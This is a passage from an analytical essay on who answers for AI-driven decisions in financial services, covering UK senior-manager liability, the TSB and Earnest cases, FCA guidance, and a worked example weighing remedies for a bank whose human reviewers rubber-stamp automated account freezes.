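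The manager's defence depends largely on what they did after the launch. At 100,000 cases a year, 5% is 5,000 people, or about 100 a week. A manager who noticed the first few hundred and sent similar cases to human staff would have a good defence. The defence would be poor if the manager kept the tool running unchanged for a year because the average customer was happy, since the duty also covers continuing breaches. Clearing the manager would not justify the firm leaving 5,000 people uncompensated.

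HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some managers consider it unduly burdensome to answer for systems they don't fully understand, while the FCA thinks it reasonable to expect them to understand. The FCA has the better argument if "understand" means knowing how often the system is wrong, how many errors the reviewers catch and who can switch it off, because a manager can know all of that without following the mathematics.

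### Who has to prove it

The regulator has to prove that a manager did not take reasonable steps. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 therefore provided that if a bank broke a rule, the responsible manager would be guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps.

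Banks objected strongly, and Parliament dropped the reversed burden of proof in 2016, before regulators had used it. The government was extending the regime to the rest of the financial sector and thought the reversal would be disproportionate for smaller firms. Andrew Bailey, then head of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), said the change made little difference to the substance of the regime.

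The burden of proof matters more when evidence is missing, because the side that bears it then loses. If nobody kept records of how a bank supervised its software, a manager who must prove they took reasonable steps is likely to lose, while a manager is fairly safe if the regulator must prove they didn't. The regulator can still demand documents and interview staff, and because financial firms have a separate duty to keep adequate records, it may be able to punish the firm for failing to keep them.

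A good argument against bringing back the reversed burden for individuals is that a manager who left three years ago may have acted carefully but no longer have access to the files, which someone else may have deleted. A bank can't make that excuse, because it chose what to record and how long to keep it. It is therefore much fairer to make the bank prove it acted carefully than to make a former employee prove it.

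### The fine on TSB's former chief information officer

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about 5.2 million customers to a new computer platform. The data arrived safely, but the platform failed, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. TSB didn't return to normal until December. In 2022 regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. By then it had paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

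In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer, £81,620. A technology company in the same group, SABIS, had built the platform and would run it. The PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure TSB checked whether SABIS could do the job. SABIS had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but part of that confirmation described what it and its suppliers expected to do, not what they had finished. The PRA thought he should have questioned it further.

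The TSB case matters for AI, even though the bank's platform was not AI, because most firms in the British survey rely mainly on suppliers' own assurances. A manager whose only evidence of oversight is a supplier's letter is in much the same position as Abarca.

The PRA could make its case because it had a letter to criticise, along with board papers and a plan. A manager who had discussed the supplier's readiness only by telephone might have been harder to pursue. Because Abarca settled, his fine was reduced by 30% and no tribunal decided how much checking would have been enough.

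Abarca took some of the blame, TSB compensated its customers, and a law firm that its board had hired published a long account of what went wrong.

### The Mills Review and the Treasury Committee

TSB's board decided to go ahead, but regulators could still identify the senior manager responsible for its technology. The FCA's Mills Review expects this to get harder as AI acts alone. It found that the Senior Managers Regime works well when software advises and people decide, but it considers meaningful human control "likely to be difficult to evidence" once people only monitor the software.

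According to the review, accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise" at that stage, yet there may also be a gap in which the regulator can't identify who was responsible in practice. Both can be true only because a bank can always name someone as responsible. If the named manager couldn't have understood or stopped the system, they would take the blame, as in Elish's crumple zone, but naming them wouldn't make anyone more careful.

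The review still defends personal liability because a firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business, while a manager who could lose their career is less likely to. It suggests that better testing tools and less opaque models could make reasonable steps easier to take. It also recommends that the FCA make sure firms can show how their controls work, including tests that continue after launch and alarms for when a system leaves its expected bounds. Firms that responded to the review wanted to know how to comply with the present system of accountability and didn't ask for a different one.

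In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the guidance was also to cover "the accountability and the level of assurance expected from senior managers" when AI causes harm. More broadly, the committee complained that the authorities were doing too little. In the Bank of England's reply, Breeden denied that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

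The FCA published guidance on 19 October, with examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists governance and accountability as one of its three main subjects. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations.

Not everyone thinks the guidance answers the committee. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said it does little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). On 24 November the FCA added a page on its expectations for AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers. Few people doubted that, but managers wanted to know how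 much checking is enough, and if Rundle is right, they still don't know.

### Massachusetts and Earnest

In the United States, a state can hold a lender accountable without identifying a responsible manager. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company.

Campbell alleged that one of Earnest's underwriting models used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Another rule had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. She also alleged that Earnest failed to test its models for unequal effects and trained them on arbitrary decisions by its staff. Earnest settled, so no court tested the allegations.

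The attorney general therefore treated the absence of testing as part of the company's wrongdoing. This approach is useful when evidence is missing, because a lender that never tests can't defend itself by saying it found no problem. The usual American approach to indirect discrimination has a similar effect. Once a claimant shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, the lender has to justify the practice, which is hard without having studied it. Federal regulators have been retreating from such cases, so a lender's exposure now depends more on the state it operates in.

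Earnest also agreed to test its models, write policies for their use and report to the attorney general's office. The settlement probably does more for future applicants than a fine alone would have, because next time there should be records to examine.

The allegation about training data matters for defenders of human review because a model that learns from arbitrary staff decisions repeats the same arbitrariness thousands of times. Human involvement at an earlier stage therefore isn't evidence of human control.

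### A bank that approved 99.99% of flagged cases

None of these cases quite settles what should happen to an institution that claims human oversight and can't prove it. Suppose a bank's software flags 200,000 accounts a year for suspected fraud and proposes to freeze them. Two reviewers must confirm each freeze. They confirm 199,980 and reject 20, an approval rate of 99.99%. (The bank is invented, and the costs below follow the earlier examples.)

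The rate suggests that the reviewers are missing errors but doesn't prove it, because perfect reviewers would produce the same rate if the software were wrong only once in 10,000 cases. So an auditor re-examines a random 1,000 freezes and finds that 50, or 5%, were wrong. That implies about 10,000 wrong freezes a year, of which the reviewers corrected at most 20, or 0.2%.

Each reviewer had 400 cases a day, or 63 seconds per case. The bank has no record of what the reviewers opened and never planted errors to test them. It paid them £80,000 a year in total. Five-minute reviews would have taken ten people and cost about £380,000 a year. At £100 of harm for each wrong freeze, customers lost about £1 million a year.

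The two reviewers aren't mainly to blame, because nobody could have done the job properly in 63 seconds. The manager who set the workload and saw the approval rate every month has much more to explain. But disciplining the manager won't compensate any customers, and regulators or lawmakers could respond to the missing evidence in several other ways.

#### Treating the decisions as fully automated

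The mildest response is to ignore the signatures. The bank would then have to give customers the protections that apply to solely automated decisions, including a human reviewer for anyone who asks. The EDPS advises institutions to do this voluntarily.

Suppose one in five customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen contests the freeze, along with one in 30 of the others. The bank would have about 8,300 cases to review. At half an hour each, the reviews would cost about £95,000, little more than the bank now pays for signatures. If reviewers caught 75% of the errors, they would release about 1,500 wrongly frozen accounts instead of 20. Customers would gain a lot from an honest label, although the other 8,500 wrongly frozen accounts would stay frozen. Laws against tipping off criminals might also limit what the bank could tell people.

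The effect on records is weak, because a bank that accepts the label no longer has to prove anything about its routine reviewers. It may sack them and stop keeping records of review. In the EU, a bank that accepts the label must also show that the law allows it to automate the decision at all, so it would have a stronger reason to keep evidence that its reviewers exercised real oversight.

#### Presuming that the bank was at fault

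Courts have long drawn conclusions against people who withhold evidence. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith wouldn't produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

A similar presumption would make the bank pay a wrongly frozen customer unless it could prove that it had reviewed her case carefully. The rule changes what the bank gains from keeping records:

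| What the bank's records show | Customer must prove carelessness | Bank must prove care |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review | Bank doesn't pay | Bank doesn't pay |
| Careless review | Bank pays | Bank pays |
| Nothing, because it kept none | Bank usually doesn't pay | Bank pays |

The best argument for a presumption against the bank is that it gives the bank a reason to keep records. If the bank has the burden of proof, records can only help it in court. The bank in the example has been able to treat records as a risk, because they can only hurt it while the customer has the burden.

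Under the GDPR, a company must already be able to demonstrate that it complies. If its breach causes damage, it is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. But the customer still has to prove the breach and the damage. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused a harm.

A presumption may still be too weak to change the bank's behaviour. If one in five of the 10,000 victims claims £100, the bank pays £200,000 a year. Proper review would cost it an extra £300,000, so losing in court would be cheaper. The bank might also produce worthless records, such as a ticked box confirming that reviewers "considered all relevant evidence". To rebut the presumption, a bank should have to produce evidence that is harder to fake, such as the rate at which its reviewers catch errors planted by an outsider.

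#### Ordering redress for everyone affected

A regulator could instead order the bank to compensate every customer whose account it wrongly froze, even if the customer never complained and the bank was not careless. This is strict liability for a group of past decisions, and it would cost the bank about £1 million a year. If ten proper reviewers caught 60% of the errors, that would fall to £400,000. The bank would hire them because it would save £600,000 in redress by spending an extra £300,000 on review.

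Someone first has to identify the customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen. If the bank can't tell which freezes are doubtful, it will have to re-examine all 200,000, at a cost of about £380,000. With good logs, it might be able to show that a single faulty rule was responsible and affected only 40,000 accounts. Checking those would cost £76,000, about £300,000 less.

A bank's logs can narrow the search for victims, but they also help the regulator find more of them. A bank that expects to do its own search has a reason to keep only the records that narrow it. An independent auditor should therefore decide which accounts to re-examine, and should assume that any account with missing records belongs in the search.

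#### Limiting volume

Defenders of human review would prefer to cap freezes at the number the bank's reviewers can properly examine. Its two reviewers can together handle 42,000 cases a year at five minutes each, so the bank would have to hire eight more or leave the other 158,000 flagged accounts open.

The bank would almost certainly hire the eight reviewers, who would cost £320,000. About 150,000 of those accounts involve real fraud, and leaving them open would cost about £12 million, at £80 each. For this bank, the cap would work as a staffing rule and disprove the claim that proper review was impossible at its scale. It wouldn't work for card payments, because no number of reviewers could act in time.

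Because the bank has to justify every increase in the cap, it has a continuing reason to measure its review capacity, but also a reason to exaggerate it. Reviewers could leave each file open for five minutes and read it for one. A regulator would do better to base increases on how many planted errors reviewers catch than on how many minutes they record.

#### Suspending the system

The harshest response is to switch off the automated freezes until the bank can prove its oversight works. No bank would want to risk that over missing logs, so the threat should be very effective if the bank believes it.

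The bank may not believe that a regulator would suspend its software, because suspension also hurts customers. In one month the software flags about 16,700 accounts, of which roughly 15,800 involve real fraud. Leaving them all open would cost about £1.3 million, more than the harm from a whole year of wrong freezes. A regulator that knows this will hesitate, so the bank may keep poor records, expecting that nobody will switch off its fraud controls.

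The threat of suspension is more believable for systems that people can do without for a while. If a lender can't show that anyone reviews its automatic refusals, a regulator could stop the refusals and let loan officers decide, as the lender in the model statement promised to do when its error rate passed 10%. Applicants would wait longer, but they would not lose their protection against fraud. For the bank, a regulator could suspend only the rules that caused the most wrong freezes, but it would need the bank's records to identify them.
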